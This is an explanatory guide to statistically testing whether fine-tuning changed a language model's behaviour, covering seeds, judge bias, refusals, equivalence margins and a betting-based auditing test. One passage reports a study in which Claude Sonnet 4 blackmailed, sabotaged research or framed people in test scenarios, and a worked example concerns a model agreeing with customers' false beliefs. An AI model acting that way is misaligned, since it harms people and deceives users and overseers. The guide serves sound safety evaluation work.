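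A direct test of regularisation would also include the training questions. A model that has fitted its training data too closely does much better on those questions than on new ones, and a regulariser should reduce that gap. W for 208 new questions can't measure the gap. NoiseFiT also changes the training objective as well as adding noise, so comparing it with the ordinary fine-tune tests both changes together.

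### The chat format and the judge

Two features of the experiment could make any fine-tuned model look different from its base, with or without noise.

All the models received their questions inside chat delimiters, markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Four of the five base models had been trained only to continue text. Such a model may have learned the answer but respond badly to the format, for example by continuing with more questions. Fine-tuning on 832 examples in that format teaches the model how to reply, and the judge may then record fewer errors even though the model has learned no new facts and is no less likely to misstate the ones it had already learned.

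Of the five models, only the version of Gemma in the study had already been trained to follow instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the other four models' scores by between 2.4 and 6.6 points but lowered Gemma's by 3.0. One would expect this if part of the gains came from learning the format. However, the models also differ in size, developer and original training data, so one exception is weak evidence. Giving the base models a few worked examples in the prompt would be an easy way to check.

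Grok 3 wrote the training questions and answers and also judged the results. If one of its answers was wrong, a model fine-tuned on that answer could learn the error and have it marked correct. Grok 3 might also rate short, direct answers like its own more highly. These effects are probably small for questions with a single well-known answer, such as who painted *Guernica*, but they could matter more for questions about what a painting depicts or what causes a disease, where several answers may be acceptable. A person or a different model could check this by rejudging a sample of the answers.

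Neither problem should favour the noisy variants over the ordinary fine-tune, because all of these models were trained on the same data in the same format. Both problems are therefore further reasons to compare the noisy variants with the ordinary fine-tune.

### The evidence in favour of noise

The experiment provides good evidence that fine-tuning with noise changed how the models answered short factual questions. It also usually raised their scores, with 28 of the 29 variants averaging higher than their base model. But fine-tuning without noise also produced most of the gain for the Llama models and all of it for Mistral.

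The evidence that noise itself helps is strongest for the two models with the smallest W. All four noisy Qwen variants scored higher than the ordinary fine-tune, by 1.4 to 7.8 points. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Gemma's score, but three of its four noisy variants scored slightly or clearly above the base model. Across the four smaller models, 12 of the 16 noisy variants scored higher than the ordinary fine-tune. This is consistent with noise protecting small models from some of the damage of fine-tuning.

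How much it helps depends on which variants one counts. The project website reports an average improvement of 7.7 points over the base. In the paper's tables, the best variant of each model leads the base by a similar average of 7.9 points, but leads the ordinary fine-tune by only 4.3. The lead over the ordinary fine-tune falls to 1.7 points if one averages the variants instead of taking the best. The best variant's score is probably too high, because Khadangi and colleagues used the same 208 questions to identify the best variant and to score it.

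Selecting the best result matters even more within categories. As evidence of better factual accuracy, the paper cites Mistral's score on disease causes, which rose from 93.3% with ordinary fine-tuning to 100% with noise. That category has six questions with five answers each, so the improvement is two answers out of 30. In nine of the 13 noisy variants, the score fell to 83.4%.

The six standard benchmarks do compare the noisy variants with the ordinary fine-tune. On MUSR, which tests reasoning in several steps, 17 of Mistral's 20 noisy variants scored higher. The same number did on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, only three did. These counts are weaker evidence than 20 independent comparisons would give, because all 20 share one ordinary fine-tune, which may have done badly on MUSR by chance.

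The same limitation applies to the best result for Qwen, a lead of 7.8 points over the ordinary fine-tune. Treating the 208 scores for each model as independent gives a z statistic of about 2, and a paired test could give a much larger one because both models answered the same questions. But both tests account only for chance variation in the questions and answers, not in the training. In the Greek reasoning experiment by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, changing only the training seed moved the score by almost 8 points.

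Someone could test whether noise helps by choosing the noise settings in advance, training the ordinary version and one noisy version of each model several times with different seeds, and comparing them on new questions. The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because each training run needs only 832 short examples and Khadangi and colleagues have published their source code and training logs.

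## From a difference in scores to a claim about behaviour

A significant Epps-Singleton test is evidence that two sets of scores come from different distributions. People usually want to claim more than that, for example that training on a certain dataset made a model less honest. Each part of such a claim needs its own check:

| Part of the claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The test works on these data | Compare the base model with itself |
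| The scores got worse | Look at the averages, the share of bad answers and a plot |
| The training data caused it | Compare with an ordinary fine-tune, over several training runs |
| The behaviour changed, not just its scoring | Have people label answers from both models, and compare lengths, refusals and cut-off answers |
| The change would appear elsewhere | Use prompts of a different kind |
| The change is large enough to matter | Fix a tolerance in advance |

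### Testing the base model against itself

Two batches of answers from the base model come from the same distribution, so a test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of the time. A single comparison shows little, because even a badly broken test sometimes fails to reject. In 100 independent comparisons, the test should reject about 5 times, and it would reject more than 10 times with a probability of only about 1%. If it rejects about 59 times, as in the earlier example with five correlated runs per prompt, the evaluator learns that it rejects too often before using it on the fine-tuned model.

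The two batches of base-model answers have to follow the design of the real comparison, with the same number of prompts and runs. Shuffling one pool of answers into two halves spreads each prompt's runs over both batches, which hides the effect of repeating prompts. If the real comparison uses the same prompts for both models, the two batches should also share their prompts. The rejection rate may then be well below 5%, which is a sign that the test is losing power. Collecting the batches in separate sessions also shows how much the results vary between sessions.

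Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, checked their own test for false rejections. They generated two sets of answers from each of three unmodified models, changing only the random seed, and repeated the comparison 24 times. The rate of false rejections stayed below 5% for every model. Twenty-four repetitions are too few to rule out a higher rate, since a test with a true rate of 10% would reject at most once in 24 tries about 29% of the time.

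### Which way the scores moved

W doesn't show the direction of a difference, so the evaluator has to look at the averages, the share of bad answers and a histogram. If the average rating rises from 80 to 82 while the share of ratings below 50 rises from 2% to 5%, the fine-tuned model is better on average but gives bad answers more often. The evaluator should decide beforehand whether the average or the share of bad answers would support the main claim. If either would be enough, both tests belong in one family for the multiple-comparisons correction.

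### What caused the difference

As the NoiseFiT case showed, attributing a change to one ingredient of the training requires a direct comparison with an ordinary fine-tune.

One trained copy of each model is enough to test whether a particular fine-tuned model differs from its base, so an auditor checking a finished product needs only more answers from that model. A claim that a dataset lowers honesty is about the training process and needs more than one trained model. The random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters, so each trained model is only one sample of what the process can produce.

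Changing only the seed can change a fine-tuned model's score a lot. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports training models five times on the same data with the same settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fine-tuned on a dataset called Dolly could have a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82. All the fine-tuned models were substantially more harmful than their base models, so the direction of the change was reliable, though its size varied.

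When an evaluator repeats the training, each training run counts as one observation, however many answers the model gives. Suppose an evaluator trains three models with the ingredient and three without, and all three models trained with it score lower than all three controls. There are 20 ways to pick three models out of six, so the two-sided p-value is 2 in 20, or 0.10. With four of each, it would be 0.029, as in the earlier example with eight scores. This kind of test therefore needs at least four training runs per version to reach the 5% level, even if the evaluator collects more answers from each model.

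*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) describes an experiment with five runs per condition on GPT-2, a small early language model. Training meant to strengthen the model's preference for one sentence pattern shifted that preference by 0.66 to 0.84, compared with −0.02 to 0.06 in the control runs. These ranges are far enough apart to show, without further statistics, that the training data caused the difference.

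Smaller effects take many more runs to establish. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that they would have needed about 11 training runs per condition to establish their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points of accuracy, and about 40 to establish an effect of 3.2 points. Other scores barely varied between their three seeds. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, averaging between 132 and 152 words, so a change in language would have been much easier to establish than a change in accuracy.

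Such repetition is rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), whose experiments use three seeds. An evaluator who can afford only one run can still report how the resulting model differs from its base, but shouldn't present the difference as an effect of the dataset.

### When the judge treats the models differently

Testing the base model against itself can't reveal a judge's biases, because both batches come from the same model. Suppose a judge marks 90% of correct answers as correct (its sensitivity) and 70% of wrong answers as wrong (its specificity). If the base model is right 60% of the time, the judge passes 0.9 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%, or 66%, of its answers. After fine-tuning, the model is right just as often, but its mistakes sound more confident and the judge catches only half of them. The pass rate rises to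 0.9 × 60% + 0.5 × 40%, or 74%. With 1,000 answers per model, W is 15.4 with one degree of freedom and the p-value is below 0.001, so the test detects a real difference in pass rates even though accuracy has not changed.

If the judge had made the same errors with both models, those errors would have shrunk any real difference in pass rates, but they would not have created a difference between identical models.

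Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that comes from medical screening. People label a sample of answers, which gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Then

true share correct = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 60% for the base model and (0.74 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.4 = 60% for the fine-tuned model. The labelling takes some work. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labelled answers, even if the judge has marked an unlimited number.

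Labelling only the base model's answers and using the resulting error rates for both models can make a false difference larger. In the example, this would change the fine-tuned model's estimated accuracy to 73%, turning a false gain of 8 points into one of 13. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem in real data. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions with known answers. Two judge models scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen, with confidence intervals that excluded zero, because they were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened these false gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points.

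Separate corrections didn't fully solve the problem either. One method gave intervals too wide to be useful, and another got the direction right but put Gemma about 14 points ahead. Fiedler advises evaluators to report the judge's error rates for each model and to weaken the claim when those rates are high or clearly differ between models. A judge may treat a fine-tuned model and its base more alike than it treated these two unrelated models, but fine-tuning often changes style, which could mislead the judge.

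The formula doesn't apply directly to ratings from 0 to 100. Instead, the evaluator can have people rate a random sample of each model's outputs, without telling them which model wrote which, and check whether the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ratings is the same for both models.

### Length, refusals and cut-off answers

Some changes in scores have simpler causes that an evaluator can find by counting. For each model, the report should give the typical answer length and the shares of refusals, cut-off answers and answers that the scoring program couldn't read. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three training runs, which differed only in their seed, the share of answers without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

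Dropping the problem answers can create a new bias. Suppose a base model averages 38 on 40 hard prompts and 78 on 160 easy ones, for an overall average of 70. The fine-tuned model gives the same answers to the easy prompts but refuses the hard ones. If the evaluator leaves out refusals, the fine-tuned model averages 78, an apparent gain of 8 points. Comparing the models on the 160 prompts that both answered shows no change in scores. Fine-tuning changed the refusal rate, which the evaluator should report as a separate result.

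### Different answers and worse answers

Liu and colleagues measured changes in answers separately from changes in accuracy. The "Thinking" variant of each model was trained to favour the logical response in 12,159 pairs, and the "Feeling" variant was trained to favour the personal one. The variants and their base models then did three labelling tasks, such as deciding whether an indirect reply to a question means yes, no or something less clear. For each task, Liu and colleagues tested how often the models used a particular label, then tested their performance against reference answers. After Holm's correction, 34 of the 36 label tests and 56 of the 72 performance tests were significant.

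In the task with indirect replies, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B labelled 23.9% of the replies unclear, compared with 2.7% for the Thinking variant and 72.4% for the Feeling variant. Accuracy also changed in this task, rising by 12 points for Thinking and falling by 35 for Feeling.

In another task, the models judged whether a speaker was committed to a claim. Feeling training reduced the share of "false" answers by 28 points in Llama 3.2 3B and by 11 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose by 7 points in the 3B model but fell by 16 points in the 8B model. Because both models' answers shifted in the same direction, a test on the labels could not have shown whether accuracy had improved.

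Liu and colleagues also ran the models on three standard benchmarks to check that training hadn't simply changed their general ability. Of 24 changes in accuracy, 22 were smaller than 1.2 points. This is reassuring except for the mathematics benchmark, where the two Qwen models scored about 12% and 16%, against 79% for Llama 3.2 3B. Scores that low from capable models probably reflect a problem with how the answers were formatted or read, in which case the benchmark can't show that the Qwen models kept their mathematical ability. Each variant also came from a single seed, and Liu and colleagues note that they didn't estimate how much the results vary between training runs.

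### How far the result reaches

A test result applies only to the prompts and settings that produced it. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the models chose between two gambling machines, one of which they had seen pay out fewer times. Llama 3.2 3B chose the less familiar machine 74% of the time, and its Feeling variant chose it 31% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to decide by objective logic, the figures were 79% and 66%, so the instruction removed most of the difference between the models.

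The risk is greatest when the training data resemble the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation, which reduced the rate to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger version of that dataset reduced it to about 1%.

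The improvement was real for scenarios of that kind, and a test comparing scores before and after training would have detected it easily. But training on those scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits covering a wider range of situations. It also made the original scenarios less useful for finding remaining problems.

Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Although these conversations looked quite different from the test, training on them achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better in the wider audit. An evaluator should therefore say how similar the training data are to the test prompts, and include some prompts that differ from both the training data and the other test prompts. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues stress that a later model's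 rate of 0% in their scenarios doesn't guarantee safety in all situations.

### Testing against a tolerance

An ordinary test can detect a change, but it can't show that the change is small enough to accept. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction in examining claims that shrinking a model hardly affects it.

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the difference is at least as large as some margin, so the evaluator needs enough data to reject that before claiming equivalence. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one against a fall at least as large as the margin and one against a rise at least that large. At the 5% level, both tests reject when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero.

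In the earlier example with 5,000 answers per model and pass rates of 60% and 59.5%, the 90% interval runs from a drop of 2.1 points to a rise of 1.1, so an evaluator can claim equivalence within 3 points but not within 2. Narrower margins require more answers. If two models both pass 60% of the time, an evaluator needs about 4,600 independent answers from each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points, but only about 410 for a margin of 10.

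A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, reports that 12 models have equivalent accuracy in the two languages, with a margin of 10 points. Four of those models differed significantly between the languages on an ordinary paired test, by at most 4.8 points. Both results are correct, but someone choosing a model for Korean users might not consider 4.8 points negligible.

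A fine-tuned model can have an average score equivalent to its base model's and still differ in the tail, so a safety evaluator should also test the share of bad answers.

### Betting that the models differ

Richter and colleagues apply a tolerance to the whole distribution of scores. Their test works like a series of bets that the two models differ:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Give the next prompt to both models and score the answers.
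3. Use a small neural network, trained only on earlier scores, to turn each score into a number. Multiply the wealth by 1 + (base model's number) − (fine-tuned model's number).
4. Divide by e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and continue.

Suppose the network has learned to score polite answers +0.2 and toxic ones −0.2. The wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if the base model's answer is polite and the fine-tuned model's is toxic, and by 0.6 if the reverse is true. For identical models, these outcomes are equally likely, so no betting strategy increases the wealth on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, which gives the 5% error level.

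This guarantee holds however often the evaluator checks the results, so they can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary tests lack this guarantee. When there is no true difference, an evaluator who compares two averages after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will still reject the null hypothesis about 19% of the time.

Richter and colleagues define the distance between the models as the largest average gain per prompt that any allowed bet could achieve. The tolerance ε reduces the gain from each bet. With ε = 0.0038, the reduction is about 0.4% per prompt, so a distance smaller than that doesn't increase the wealth on average.

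They first tried the test without a tolerance, on models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80% of the time. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks unrelated to toxicity, and all five versions became more toxic. With a tolerance of 0.0038 and 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five every time. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached each version's estimated distance from the original. In two cases where the tolerance exceeded that distance, the test still rejected the null hypothesis in 3 of 24 repetitions, but a test with a true error rate of 5% would reject it three or more times about 12% of the time.

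Like W, the test detects a difference but not its direction. In another experiment, it needed only about 100 prompts to distinguish Llama 3's translations from those of Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, because Aya's were better. It also can't be expected to find a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger.

The betting test's null hypothesis is that the change is within the tolerance, so failing to reject it doesn't show that the change is that small. The test suits a developer who wants an alarm during training. A regulator who wants evidence that a model has not changed much should ask for an equivalence test, where a developer with too little data can't show that the change is within the tolerance.

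### Who sets the tolerance

Researchers have chosen tolerances in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *NOLLI* uses a margin of 10 points, which matches the width its designers allowed for each level of difficulty. Richter and colleagues based their tolerance of 0.0038 on the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. For translation, they used the distance between simple prompts and prompts with worked examples.

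These reference points make an abstract distance easier to interpret, but they don't show how much change is acceptable. If raters disagree by 5 points, a drop of 3 is hard to see in a single answer but could still matter across millions. A safety tolerance should start from the number of additional harmful cases. For a product with a million conversations a day, a rise of half a percentage point in harmful advice means 5,000 more cases daily.

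A developer benefits from a generous tolerance, and anyone who has already seen the results can choose one that they satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would satisfy, but treats these margins only as limits on the size of the effect, not as proof of equivalence. This is sensible for a study that set no margin in advance. For a release decision, whoever is accountable for any harm, such as a regulator or a safety team that can block the release, should set the tolerance before the test. Publishing the confidence interval lets others apply a stricter tolerance.

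The tolerance should also apply to the total change since the last full evaluation. Ten updates that each lower a pass rate by 1 point would all be within a 3-point tolerance when compared with the previous version, but together they would lower it by 10 points.

### One result written up three ways

Suppose a travel company fine-tunes a chat model on customer conversations, some of them rewritten in a warmer style. The company wants to know whether the warmer style makes the model agree with customers' mistakes. Each model answers its own random sample of 400 messages that contain a false belief, and a judge rates every answer from 0 (endorses the mistake) to 100 (corrects it). The evaluator decides in advance that an answer rated below 50 counts as bad. The base model gives 24 bad answers and the fine-tuned model gives 56, and the Epps-Singleton statistic W is 19.6.

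An overclaimed version would be:

> Training on warm replies makes language models dishonest (W = 19.6, p < 0.001).

The evaluator has tested one model from one training run, without a control, on one kind of mistake. A more careful writer might retreat to this:

> The score distributions of the base model and the fine-tuned model differ (W = 19.6, four degrees of freedom, p < 0.001).

This is correct, but a reader can't tell whether the model got better or worse, by how much, or why. To say more, the evaluator trains four models with the warmer conversations and four with the original ones, and does the other checks. The results would support a version like this:

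> Rewriting some training conversations in a warmer style made this model agree more often with customers' false beliefs. Four training runs with the rewriting gave 12%, 13%, 14% and 17% bad answers, and four runs without it gave 6%, 7%, 7% and 8%. The averages differ by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 10, permutation p = 0.029), which exceeds the 2-point tolerance the company's safety team set beforehand. The base model gave 6% bad answers, and the distribution of its scores differed from the first warm model's (Epps-Singleton W = 19.6, four degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). In 100 comparisons of the base model with itself, the same test found a difference 4 times at the 5% level. Raters who did not know which model wrote each answer read 400 answers from each group and judged that 13% of the warm models' answers and 6% of the others endorsed the customer's mistake. Both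 groups refused about 1% of messages and wrote answers of similar length. All the messages were single questions in English about travel bookings, so longer conversations, other subjects and other base models would need separate tests.
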